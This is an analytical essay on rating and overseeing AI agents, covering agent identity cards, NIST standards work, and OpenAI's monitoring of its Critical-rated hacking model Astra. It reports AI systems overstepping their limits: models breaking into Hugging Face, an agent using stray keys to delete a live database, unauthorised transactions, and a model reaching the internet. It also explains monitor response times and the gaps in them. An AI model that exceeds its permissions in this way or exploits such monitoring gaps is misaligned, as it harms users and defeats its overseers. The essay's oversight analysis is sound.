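Current practice already mixes capability thresholds with risk estimates. DeepMind's threshold for weapons refers to expected harm. For its legal framework, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The Code of Practice requires developers to define tiers by capability but lets them add risk estimates.

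The compromise is the best option available, as long as developers publish the risk estimates behind their thresholds. A capability limit is easier to test and harder to argue away in the week before a release. Publishing the estimates would let outsiders challenge the choice of 40 hours over 20 or 80, and notice when a developer had raised the limit without new evidence that the danger was smaller.

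## From a model's rating to the agents built on it

A law firm and a software company might both build agents on a model that its developer has rated "High" for hacking. The law firm's agent summarises contracts, and the software company's agent repairs live servers. The rating is the same for both because the developer assigned it before either agent existed. To decide how closely to watch each agent, someone has to examine what each company has added to the model and what its agent can access.

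Ziosi and colleagues say that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. They consider this especially hard for the most advanced systems, whose capabilities depend on prompts, tools and the other systems they connect to.

### What changes between a model and an agent

Scaffolding can turn a model that fails at a task into an agent that succeeds, for instance by making it check its work and try again. The company that writes the scaffolding often has no contact with the company that trained the model, so it's possible that nobody has tested the two together.

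Tools determine which of a model's abilities can have consequences. If the law firm gives its summariser an email tool, the summariser could send contracts to people outside the firm.

Permissions determine how far each tool reaches, and people often grant more than they realise. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned about this in *Back to the Future*, which describes people who share their passwords with agents or run agents under their own computer accounts. The agent can then do anything its user can, and its actions appear in the records as the user's. Agents may also find keys left in a file, as the PocketOS agent did. A rating of an agent's access should therefore cover everything it could reach, including stray keys. By that standard, the PocketOS agent had access to the live database, although its task was in a test version.

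An agent with access to several harmless sources can combine them into something sensitive. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined. For example, a travel calendar, a staffing plan and a list of expiring leases might together reveal which office a company is about to close.

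Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A company that trains a model on its own customer records may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. After this training, the developer's test results are for a version of the model that the company no longer uses.

An agent with memory can work on a project for weeks, but it can also carry a mistake or a malicious instruction from one session to the next. Chan and colleagues note that a user can stop an agent and start another with the same memory. An overseer who treats the second agent as new will miss what the first one did.

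Agents can also start sub-agents, each of which can malfunction or come under attack. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. A limit on the original agent achieves little if its sub-agents have wider permissions.

Finally, many agents together can cause harm that no single agent would. Chan and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and helped drive share prices down within minutes. They also warn that agents built on the same model may share its faults.

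Suppose 100 companies use trading agents, and each agent has a 1% chance on any day of misreading the news and selling everything. If the errors are independent, an average of one company sells per day, and the chance that all 100 sell on the same day is practically zero. But if the agents share a model and all misread the same news, all 100 companies sell together on an average of one day in 100, and none sell on the other days. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, so rating each agent separately would not reveal the difference.

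### One model, three agents

Suppose three companies build agents on the model rated High for hacking. One agent summarises documents, one writes and repairs software, and one trades shares. This table compares them on four factors.

| | Document summariser | Coding agent | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | High for hacking | High for hacking | High for hacking |
| Access | Reads uploaded files; cannot change or send anything | Command line, live servers and a customer database | Market data and an account with $50,000 |
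| Autonomy | Low: writes one reply, which a person reads | High: takes hundreds of steps and seldom asks | High: trades all day without approval |
| Domain | Office work | Business software | Finance |

The capability row is the same for every agent in the table, so it can't rank them. It also doesn't measure the trading agent's main danger, which is poor judgement about markets. Safety frameworks have no threshold for that, so the agent could lose a customer's savings even if its model falls below every threshold in the developer's framework.

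To see roughly how much the other factors matter, suppose each agent makes a serious error once in every 10,000 tasks and works every day of the year.

| Agent | Tasks a day | Serious errors a year | Loss from each | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document summariser | 200 | 7.3 | $500 | $3,650 |
| Coding agent | 50 | 1.8 | $200,000 | $365,000 |
| Trading agent | 20 | 0.73 | $50,000 | $36,500 |

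The summariser makes the most errors but does the least damage, because a person reads its work and it can't act on its own mistakes. The coding agent is the most dangerous, with an expected loss 100 times the summariser's.

This order can change quickly, even while the model's rating stays the same. If the trading agent's owner puts $5 million in the account, the agent's expected loss rises to $3.65 million a year and it becomes the most dangerous of the three. If the software company confines its coding agent to a test copy, where an error costs $1,000, the expected loss falls to about $1,800 and that agent becomes the safest.

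Capability still matters, because it affects how far an overseer can trust the limits on access. A weak model will probably stay inside a restricted account because it can't find a way out. A model that is good at hacking might find one, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. The risk is greatest for the coding agent because it has a command line, while the summariser has the same skill but no tool to use it with.

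### Agent cards

A bank that receives a request from an agent can't inspect the agent's model, tools or instructions. Chan and colleagues propose attaching an agent card to the agent's identifier, which would give the bank some of this information. Besides evaluation results, the card could list earlier incidents, the sector the agent is meant for, and whether a person or another agent started it.

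Suppose the trading agent asks its owner's bank to move $20,000 into the trading account. The agent's card lists the model's test results, the agent's tools and a limit of $5,000 per transfer. Because the request exceeds that limit, the bank can refuse it or hold the payment until the owner approves it. A travel website might let any agent search for flights but accept bookings only from agents with a card. If several customers complain about a fraudulent agent, a regulator could use the identifier to find its card and ask the company that runs the agent to investigate or shut it down.

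The card is useful only if its contents are true, and no single party knows all of them. The developer knows the test results, the company that runs the agent knows its tools and scaffolding, and the owner knows the spending limit. Each could sign its own part to prevent a careless company from copying good results from a safer model. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent bodies may need to certify identifiers, much as certificate authorities vouch for websites.

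Theft is also a problem because, as NIST explains, many of the digital keys and tokens that agents carry work for anyone who obtains them, so they don't prove identity. Newer standards can require the holder to prove it also has a matching secret key, which makes a stolen token much less useful.

A truthful card can still mislead if it leaves out the test conditions. In OpenAI's simulated offices, GPT-5.6 Sol made far more unauthorised transactions without the standard instructions about asking the user. A card that listed only the results with those instructions would badly understate the risk for a company that had left them out. The card should therefore give the conditions of each test as well as the score, and the bank should be able to see whether the agent still meets them.

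The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a submission to NIST, proposes requiring agents to hold a certificate of safe behaviour before they act in sensitive settings. A bank could easily check such a certificate. But GPT-6 Astra behaved perfectly in one hacking test and badly in another, so whether it earned a certificate could depend on which test the certifier chose. The bank would learn more from a list of test results than from a pass.

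Cards can also reveal private information about the people who use agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, imagines someone who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No company involved in the booking needs to know all of that. Yet Chan and colleagues list the user's goals among the things a card could include.

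Flanagan is particularly worried that identifiers could let different services combine what they know about a person. One way to reduce this risk is to give the agent a different identifier for each service and let only the company that runs the agent keep the list connecting them. A regulator could still trace the agent, but a bank and a clinic couldn't easily match their records. The bank can also check a spending limit without knowing the agent's goal.

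### Standards and products in 2026

NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published the same month, proposes a practical project on identity. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

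The project would mostly adapt standards that companies already use for other software. OAuth lets a program use part of someone's account without the password, so an agent could get permission to read a calendar but not to change it. SPIFFE gives each running program an identity that other programs can verify. SCIM could help a company create an agent's identity in many systems at once and cancel it when the agent's work is done.

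The paper covers agents inside companies and agencies. It leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so it doesn't address the case of a bank or website that receives a request from a stranger's agent. Booth and colleagues also ask which information is essential to an agent's identity, but they don't propose including evaluation results.

Progress is slow. According to the project web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the responses but is still collecting comments to help it draft a project description. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) The government has the same problem with its own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August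 that agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

Engineers who write internet standards are working on the more basic question of what an identifier should refer to. Flanagan describes discussions at a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force about the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. A bank needs to identify the software to block all agents with a known flaw, but to investigate one bad payment it needs to identify the copy, and perhaps the sub-agent that the copy started. Flanagan adds that neither kind of identity shows whether the agent has permission to make the payment.

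Companies are already selling parts of a solution. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that controls agents as they run and can add monitoring in the hardware. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) reports that several identity organisations are developing ways to verify agents and obtain human approval. One of them is the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passwordless sign-in. NIST says FIDO's work on credentials that tie an agent to its user is still at an early stage.

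Some agents already have a file called an agent card. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025, this file tells other agents what an agent can do and how to contact it. The card that Chan and colleagues propose, which would contain safety results that a bank could act on, still appears to be only an idea.

### Rating by model or by use

The EU's AI Act regulates powerful models and, separately, how AI systems are used. It lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and a system in a listed area can fall outside the high-risk category if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. A company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of the system's provider.

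This approach ranks the three agents very differently from a ranking by expected loss. The summariser would become high-risk if a company used it to score job applicants, even though it can only read and write text. The coding agent and the trading agent would usually fall outside the list. In finance, the list covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading, which the EU regulates through separate rules for investment firms.

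Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, comes closer to the comparison of the three agents. Under this voluntary guidance, organisations that use agents should consider the domain, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, whether its actions are reversible, and how much it does on its own. A coding agent that can delete live data would attract attention on nearly all of these points, whatever its industry.

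| Basis of the rating | Summariser that scores job applicants | Coding agent on live servers | Trading agent with its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's capability | High | High | High |
| EU list of uses | High-risk | Usually not high-risk | Usually not high-risk |
| Singapore's factors | Sensitive domain and data, but read-only | Wide access, high autonomy, some irreversible actions | High autonomy; completed trades are hard to undo |

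The case for rating models is partly practical. A developer with specialist staff can test a model once and get a result relevant to thousands of agents, whereas a car-rental software company can't run its own hacking evaluation. A model's rating also covers undeclared uses, which matters because criminals will not register their agents as high-risk. And some abilities are dangerous in any setting, as Shevlane and colleagues argued in discussing the draft EU law.

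Supporters of rating by use can reply that most harm from agents will be ordinary, such as deleted files, bad trades and unfair hiring decisions, and that a model doesn't have to be above any threshold to cause it. Rating by use also avoids close oversight of harmless agents. If every agent built on a High model needed the closest oversight, the law firm would have to pay for detailed logs of a program that can only summarise contracts, and its clients would lose privacy for little benefit.

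Rating agents by use has two serious weaknesses. A general-purpose agent may book a flight and then screen job applicants, so its category depends on the task. The company that runs the agent also usually rates it, and has a reason to describe its use as harmless. Singapore's questions about access handle the second problem better, because an auditor can more easily check whether an agent has a key to a database than what the company intended.

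The two approaches work best together. A model's rating should set a minimum that applies to every agent built on it, including protection against criminal use. The agent's access, autonomy and domain should then add to that minimum. A good score on one factor shouldn't cancel a bad score on another, because a trading agent with excellent test results can still empty an account.

The agent also needs a new rating when it changes. Booth and colleagues ask whether rules on access could update automatically when an agent gains new tools. In a simple version, the system that grants permissions would withhold each new one until someone had rated the agent again. If the law firm decides to let its summariser send email, someone should rate it again before it sends the first message.

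### Agents that run without a provider

All of this assumes that some company runs the agent, or at least the model inside it, and can see its inputs and outputs. But a person who downloads an open-weight model can run an agent on a home computer or a rented server without such a company. NIST notes that agents on users' own machines are hard to keep in a central register, even within one organisation. Chan and colleagues add that a user may combine systems from several providers, none of which sees enough to recognise the result as a dangerous agent.

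Cloud companies could detect some of these agents, because a customer who runs thousands at once uses a lot of computing power. Chan and colleagues suggest that these companies could ask such customers for proof of identifiers, monitoring or logs. This would miss small operations, and a single agent on a home computer can be enough to empty someone's bank account.

Banks, shops and other online services would still receive the agent's requests wherever it runs, and they could refuse agents without identifiers. However, an agent can avoid this check by using a website as a person would. NIST warns that businesses may struggle to tell agents from people, especially when users share their passwords with agents. A service could ask for proof that a human is present before any risky action, but Chan and colleagues expect that agents may forge identity documents or steal real ones.

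A card from such an agent is also hard to trust because its owner may have trained away the model's safeguards and kept the original test results. Chan and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that can confirm which software a computer is running, and these might reveal the change. They work only if the service can trust the hardware, which is difficult when the agent's owner controls it.

Identifiers will do more to control careless users than criminals. A small business that runs its own agent has little reason to hide it and would benefit if a bank caught a payment the agent made by mistake. A fraudster will leave the identifier out or fake it. But if most honest users' agents carry identifiers, unidentified activity becomes more suspicious, and services can concentrate their checks on it.

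Monitoring cloud customers could greatly reduce privacy. Chan and colleagues point out that a handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Those companies could infer private facts from what their customers run, and hackers could steal the records. People who run their own agents often do so to keep their files away from large companies, and this monitoring would remove that protection.

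Chan and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the burden of identifiers. Free software could add identifiers to home-made agents, and a non-profit could certify them at no charge, as Let's Encrypt does for websites. The law could reduce liability for people who use identifiers, rather than ban agents that lack them. Investigators could see only combined statistics until they show a compelling need for a named person's records.

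The most useful limit is to require identifiers only where an agent could do serious harm. Chan and colleagues give the example of scientific services that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, and large payments are another reasonable candidate. An agent run at home to sort photographs or compare flights would need no identifier, but the same agent would need one to order DNA or move $50,000.

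## What oversight a rating sets off

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best publicly documented case of a rating changing how closely a developer monitors its agents. On 7 August 2026, the company suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. By 3 September, it had released Astra and extended its monitoring from selected activities inside the company to all tool use by customers' Astra agents.

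### The finding of 7 August

In early August, OpenAI tested the programming and hacking skills of Astra, which was still in development. Based on the results and experts' assessments, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this the next day. It had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

OpenAI acted on the suspicion without waiting for proof. It began moving Astra's tests into isolated environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and better protecting its parameters from theft. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It also began monitoring every agentic use of the model inside the company, including training and testing, with staff on call to review and interrupt risky activity.

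OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, because a model that can break into well-defended systems could do damage from inside a research lab. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which first reported the finding, added that development would be slower until the right safeguards were in place.

### Why OpenAI paused its training

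Several pauses overlapped that summer, and not all of them resulted from the finding about Astra. Immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let the work resume one job at a time. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer.

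The company gave more than one reason. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes its statement that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the break-in had made them more urgent. According to the newsletter thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

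OpenAI might therefore have paused some training even if Astra had scored badly at hacking. We can be more confident that the finding led OpenAI to pause the Astra work that fell short of the new requirements and to add monitoring of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

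OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

### The further tests

Fortune reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined Astra was Critical, but OpenAI's own post that day described the evidence as preliminary. The company was still trying to find out whether the first results reflected real skill.

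Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. But the flaws were public, so Astra may have seen them in training, and a perfect score meant that the test couldn't measure any ability beyond that level.

OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol and needed far less output. It also found and used two flaws that had not been publicly known, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers.

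Those two flaws are better evidence against memorisation than the score, because nobody had published them for Astra to learn. The score is also limited because all 20 items came from one program, V8, while OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model could be unusually good at attacking V8 and mediocre at attacking other systems.

Experts tested Astra more broadly, on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both, it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. These were only a few targets, so OpenAI had to judge whether the skill would carry over to others. Its judgement seems reasonable, since browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software that most people use.

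The published results come from tests of Astra with the access OpenAI gives approved security specialists through the Daybreak Blue programme. The version available to ordinary customers would refuse much of this work, so testing that version would have understated the model's skill.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later. It had been applying its strictest precautions for more than three weeks by then, so the late confirmation did not leave the model unprotected. However, outsiders had almost no time to examine the evidence before customers got the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI declined on 1 September to give a specific release date.

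### Two dangers at release

OpenAI's safeguards for release address two dangers. A criminal might use Astra to attack someone, or Astra might attack someone while pursuing an ordinary task, with no malicious user involved. The second danger also exists inside OpenAI, where the users are its own staff.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably as a safeguard against criminals. On a set of prompts designed to trick a model into helping with prohibited hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. The gap may overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI says in the system card that it designed similar prompts to get past earlier models, so Sol's low score is partly a result of how the tests were made.

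Even stopping 91.5% of attempts would not be enough on its own, because a criminal who made 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. OpenAI adds separate checks on the system, stricter refusals for accounts it considers high-risk, and a team that responds to newly discovered tricks at any hour.

OpenAI's standard release also refuses advanced security tasks, including writing a proof of concept, which demonstrates that a flaw can be exploited. A small group of testers got fuller access first, with Daybreak Blue to follow.

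OpenAI guards against the agent's own actions first by training the model to stay within its instructions, and then by monitoring it as a second layer. Astra's good results in the honeypot and refused-permission tests support relying on training first, but its attacks in AISI's test are a good reason to have monitoring as well.

### How the monitoring grew

Before the summer, OpenAI focused its monitoring on staff use of its best models and on major training runs. It did not monitor every test or training run in which a model used tools. OpenAI set out broader requirements on 18 August, and coverage kept growing after that.

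| Announced in 2026 | Models covered | What OpenAI monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra | All agentic use inside the company |
| 18 August | Sol's capability or higher | All reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools |
| 3 September | Astra | All tool use by customers' agents |
| 29 October | Astra's capability or higher | Every reinforcement learning run and evaluation |

The October row comes from OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The August rules applied only when a model was using tools. The October wording doesn't have that limit, so it appears to cover more of the training and testing of the most capable models.

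These tiers apply the idea that developers should collect more information about high-risk agents. But the tiers are based on capability, and OpenAI's announced requirements for Sol are narrower than those for Astra, even though Sol did worse in most of the company's conduct tests. A developer that added oversight based on conduct results would oversee Sol's agents more closely than these tiers do.

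Limiting monitoring to agents that use tools is a simple way to take access into account. The document summariser in the earlier example would probably not be monitored, which suits its low risk. But the rule is crude, because it treats a coding agent in a test copy the same as one on live servers. Both use tools, although the expected loss from the second was 200 times as high in the earlier example. The company that runs the agent has to make that distinction itself.

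OpenAI bases its security rules on the task as well as the model. The strictest level of isolation applies to any work involving Astra or a specialised hacking model, and to all other hacking-related work, even when a weaker model does it.

The measures that OpenAI announced for Astra give outsiders little visibility. A bank or a website would not learn from any of them that the agent making a request was built on a Critical model. OpenAI can see a customer's agent misbehave and stop it, but the bank has to decide whether to trust the agent without knowing its rating.

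### After an alert

Inside the company, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at the highest priority. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

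Under this rule, the agent is paused by default when staff are unsure whether it is doing harm. Without the rule, staff who got an ambiguous alert at three in the morning might leave the agent running until someone could prove that it was doing harm.

The two periods could still add up to an hour. Suppose an agent tries to break into a server every 30 seconds, with a 2% chance of success each time. In an hour it makes 120 tries and, if they are independent, has about a 91% chance of getting in. If a monitor stopped it after one minute, the chance would be about 4%. The deletion of the PocketOS database took nine seconds, so even a one-minute response would have been too late. Alerts that people review are useful against slow harm, but developers have to rely on isolation, limited permissions and automatic blocks against fast harm.

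OpenAI made the first response automatic for customers. When the monitor stops a potentially unauthorised action in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. The task stops altogether if the agent is one that a company built through OpenAI's API.

Asking the user to approve an action makes sense when the agent may have exceeded its instructions, because the user knows what those instructions were meant to allow. But a criminal user would approve the action, so OpenAI needs separate safeguards for agents that exceed their instructions and users who misuse them, even when both involve the same command.

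### Changes since the release

On 20 September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, this time because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, which lasted until 1 October, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

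OpenAI described the new arrangements on 18 November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model must pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. A central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. On 9 November, according to its *Safety* news page, OpenAI had also introduced Control Room, which it describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

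The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time people take to decide. If the decision takes half an hour, a faster switch saves little time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This may be the more important improvement because it removes the human delay, at least for this kind of breach.

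The August measures applied only to one model, because of its rating, while several of the November measures apply to frontier training in general. As more models reach the top level, precautions first taken for one exceptional model are becoming routine.

### Earlier cases

Developers had tightened their safeguards in response to dangerous capabilities before Astra, but they had mostly been worried about malicious users.

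In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter tier of protection in its safety policy. It did so because it could no longer rule out, as it had with earlier models, that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons capable of mass casualties. It had not established that the model needed this tier. Anthropic added filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related requests and strengthened its defences against theft of the model. On the same day it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its ordinary protections.

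OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the agent as High for biological and chemical weapons, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had begun preparing for a High rating in June 2025, when it announced stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts. Under the biology safeguards, OpenAI monitored for dangerous requests and could act against the accounts that made them.

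ChatGPT agent also asked for permission before taking consequential steps such as making a purchase. The biology rating did not trigger those controls. They addressed the agent's own mistakes, and any agent that can spend money needs them, whatever its biology rating.

Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use the model to secure their software, and cited a leap in the model's hacking ability as the reason. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had really jumped, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. By then, Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

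OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which failures in use, rather than a rating, led to closer oversight. A limited number of staff were using a model trained for long tasks when it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring that covers a whole session. It also gave users more ways to see and control what the model was doing, and then restored limited access.

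| Case | What prompted the response | Against malicious users | Against the agent's own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Dangerous weapons capability not ruled out | Filters on weapons requests; protection against theft | Not the focus |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Precautionary High rating for biology | Monitoring for dangerous biology; action against accounts | Confirmation of important steps, unrelated to the rating |
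| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Leap in hacking ability | Access only for selected organisations | Not the focus |
| OpenAI's long-running model, July 2026 | Misbehaviour in use by staff | Not the focus | Paused access; new tests; monitoring of whole sessions |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Critical hacking not ruled out, later confirmed | Stricter refusals; advanced features withheld | Isolation; monitoring of all tool use; conduct tests before staff use |

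The targets differ for good reason. Knowledge of biology is dangerous mainly when a person uses it in a laboratory, so a developer can concentrate on who is asking and what they ask for. A hacking agent can carry out the attack itself, and once it is skilled enough to get out of a restricted environment, its conduct becomes a security problem even when every user is honest.

The July case also shows the limits of relying on ratings. No capability threshold prompted the response, and the tests before deployment had missed the problem. OpenAI found it because a small group was already using the model under conditions that let the company notice and pause. A staged release like this is a useful backstop when tests miss a problem.

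### Computing costs and interrupted work

OpenAI estimates that monitoring costs roughly 20% as much as the agent's own computing, though this varies a great deal between kinds of work. At that rate, monitoring $50,000 of agent activity would cost about $10,000. If the monitoring prevented half the expected loss, it would save $182,500 a year for the coding agent in the earlier example, which easily justifies the cost. For the summariser it would save only $1,825, so the same spending would be wasteful.

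OpenAI says that extending the system to customers has come at "significant compute cost". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), citing The Register, reports that a company spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost directly on to customers. OpenAI still has to recover the money somehow, but it is better not to charge separately for the monitoring, because that would give customers a reason to look for a way to avoid it.

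False alarms may burden customers more. OpenAI warned that the checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. Long tasks have more chances to set off a false alarm, and stopping one wastes more work. If the chance of a false alarm were 0.1% in each hour, about one in 25 tasks lasting 40 hours would stop, compared with one in 1,000 tasks lasting one hour.

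Companies that build their own agents are disrupted the most, because their tasks stop and the user isn't offered a review. If an agent stops halfway through moving customer records, some records may be in the new system and some in the old. The company needs a way to resume or undo such jobs before it relies on the agent.

OpenAI has replied that it will adjust the checks to reduce unnecessary interruptions. In the longer term, it wants models to behave well enough that the monitoring never has to intervene. That would solve the customers' problem, but until conduct tests predict behaviour in new settings more reliably, it is reasonable to accept interruptions to agents that can do serious damage.

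### Privacy

Monitoring all of Astra's tool use means checking many people who have done nothing suspicious. A clinic's booking agent gets the same first inspection as a criminal's hacking agent. OpenAI's monitors check an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and a booking agent's reasoning may include why a patient needs an appointment.

The loss of privacy depends heavily on how long the developer keeps flagged sessions and who can open them. A developer could reasonably monitor everyone while keeping detailed records only of sessions that set off an alert.

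Monitoring for misuse is harder because the developer has to judge the person. OpenAI looks at a wider range of activity from users it considers high-risk. A penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems with permission, may look very much like a criminal hacker. If OpenAI wrongly rates the tester high-risk, they get more surveillance and a less useful product. Monitoring an agent's own conduct can avoid some of this, because the developer can check whether the agent exceeded its instructions without judging the user's character.

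### Delay and access for defenders

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new standards had also brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", with many Astra jobs still paused while engineers moved them to more secure environments. It gave safety and alignment work priority. In November it said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. A few weeks' delay is expensive for the company if competitors don't wait, but it harms the public little compared with running a model that may be Critical without adequate controls.

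Safeguards can also delay defenders. The skill that lets a criminal break into a hospital's server also lets the hospital's staff find the flaw first. Defenders routinely produce proofs of concept, because a busy software maintainer may not fix a flaw until someone shows that it is serious. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would create more friction for defenders at launch than it ultimately wanted. Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, told reporters that these capabilities would help defenders but could also make attackers more effective without safeguards.

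Giving a small group access first makes sense while the safeguards are new. One criminal with full access could attack thousands of organisations, while a month's wait only sets a defender back by a month. But this argument weakens as the wait grows, because attackers may get similar abilities from other models. On 5 November, nine weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, an agent for security work.

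Who gets access first matters as much as when. Large technology companies and security firms are easy to vet and can use a powerful tool well. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program is harder to vet and less able to find flaws without help. A developer that restricts a model because of its hacking ability should therefore use it to look for flaws on behalf of organisations that can't get access.

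## What the tests can and cannot establish

OpenAI restricted Astra because of some test results and released it partly because of others. Whether a result can justify such a decision depends on what the developer concludes from it. In the earlier example, a developer fears its model could help criminals break into hospital networks. After its tests, the developer might make any of four claims, each harder to support than the last.

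1. *The agent broke into a practice network.* A record of the run is enough, as long as the scoring was sound and the agent didn't cheat.
2. *The agent cannot break into a hospital's network.* The developer needs grounds to believe that nobody could get the agent to succeed, whatever tools they gave it and however often they tried.
3. *The agent would not break in without permission.* The developer needs to know how the agent behaves when it believes its actions are real, including in situations that nobody tested.
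4. *Selling the agent to hospitals is acceptably safe.* The developer needs to know how likely and how severe the harm would be, given the agent's actual users, permissions and safeguards, and how much harm is acceptable.

Present tests are good at showing that an agent did something. They give much weaker support to the other claims.

### Why a success is stronger evidence than a failure

An agent that breaks into the practice network almost certainly has the skill to do so. An agent that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have had a bad prompt, a broken tool or bad luck.

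Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that an agent has a certain skill. An agent with the skill passes the test 60% of the time, and an agent without it passes 1% of the time, by cheating or through a scoring error. A pass raises the chance that the agent has the skill to 98%, while a failure lowers it only to 29%.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a success as a lower bound on what the agent can do. The ability demonstrated may still be narrower than it sounds. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark behind OpenAI's honeypot test, gives the model a description of a flaw and switches off standard security protections. A pass therefore shows that the agent can turn a known flaw into an attack on weakened software, but not that it can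 find the flaw itself or get past the usual defences.

### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose an agent has a chance p of succeeding on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures, at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

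If an agent fails to break in on all 100 test runs, its true success rate could still be about 3%. If the rate were any higher, 100 straight failures would happen less than one time in 20. The same reasoning gives the 3/n limit for conduct tests in which n runs show no misconduct. Over 10,000 customer uses, a 3% rate would mean about 300 break-ins, so 100 failed test runs can't rule out that many.

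| Runs without a success | Highest compatible success rate | Successes that rate would produce in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
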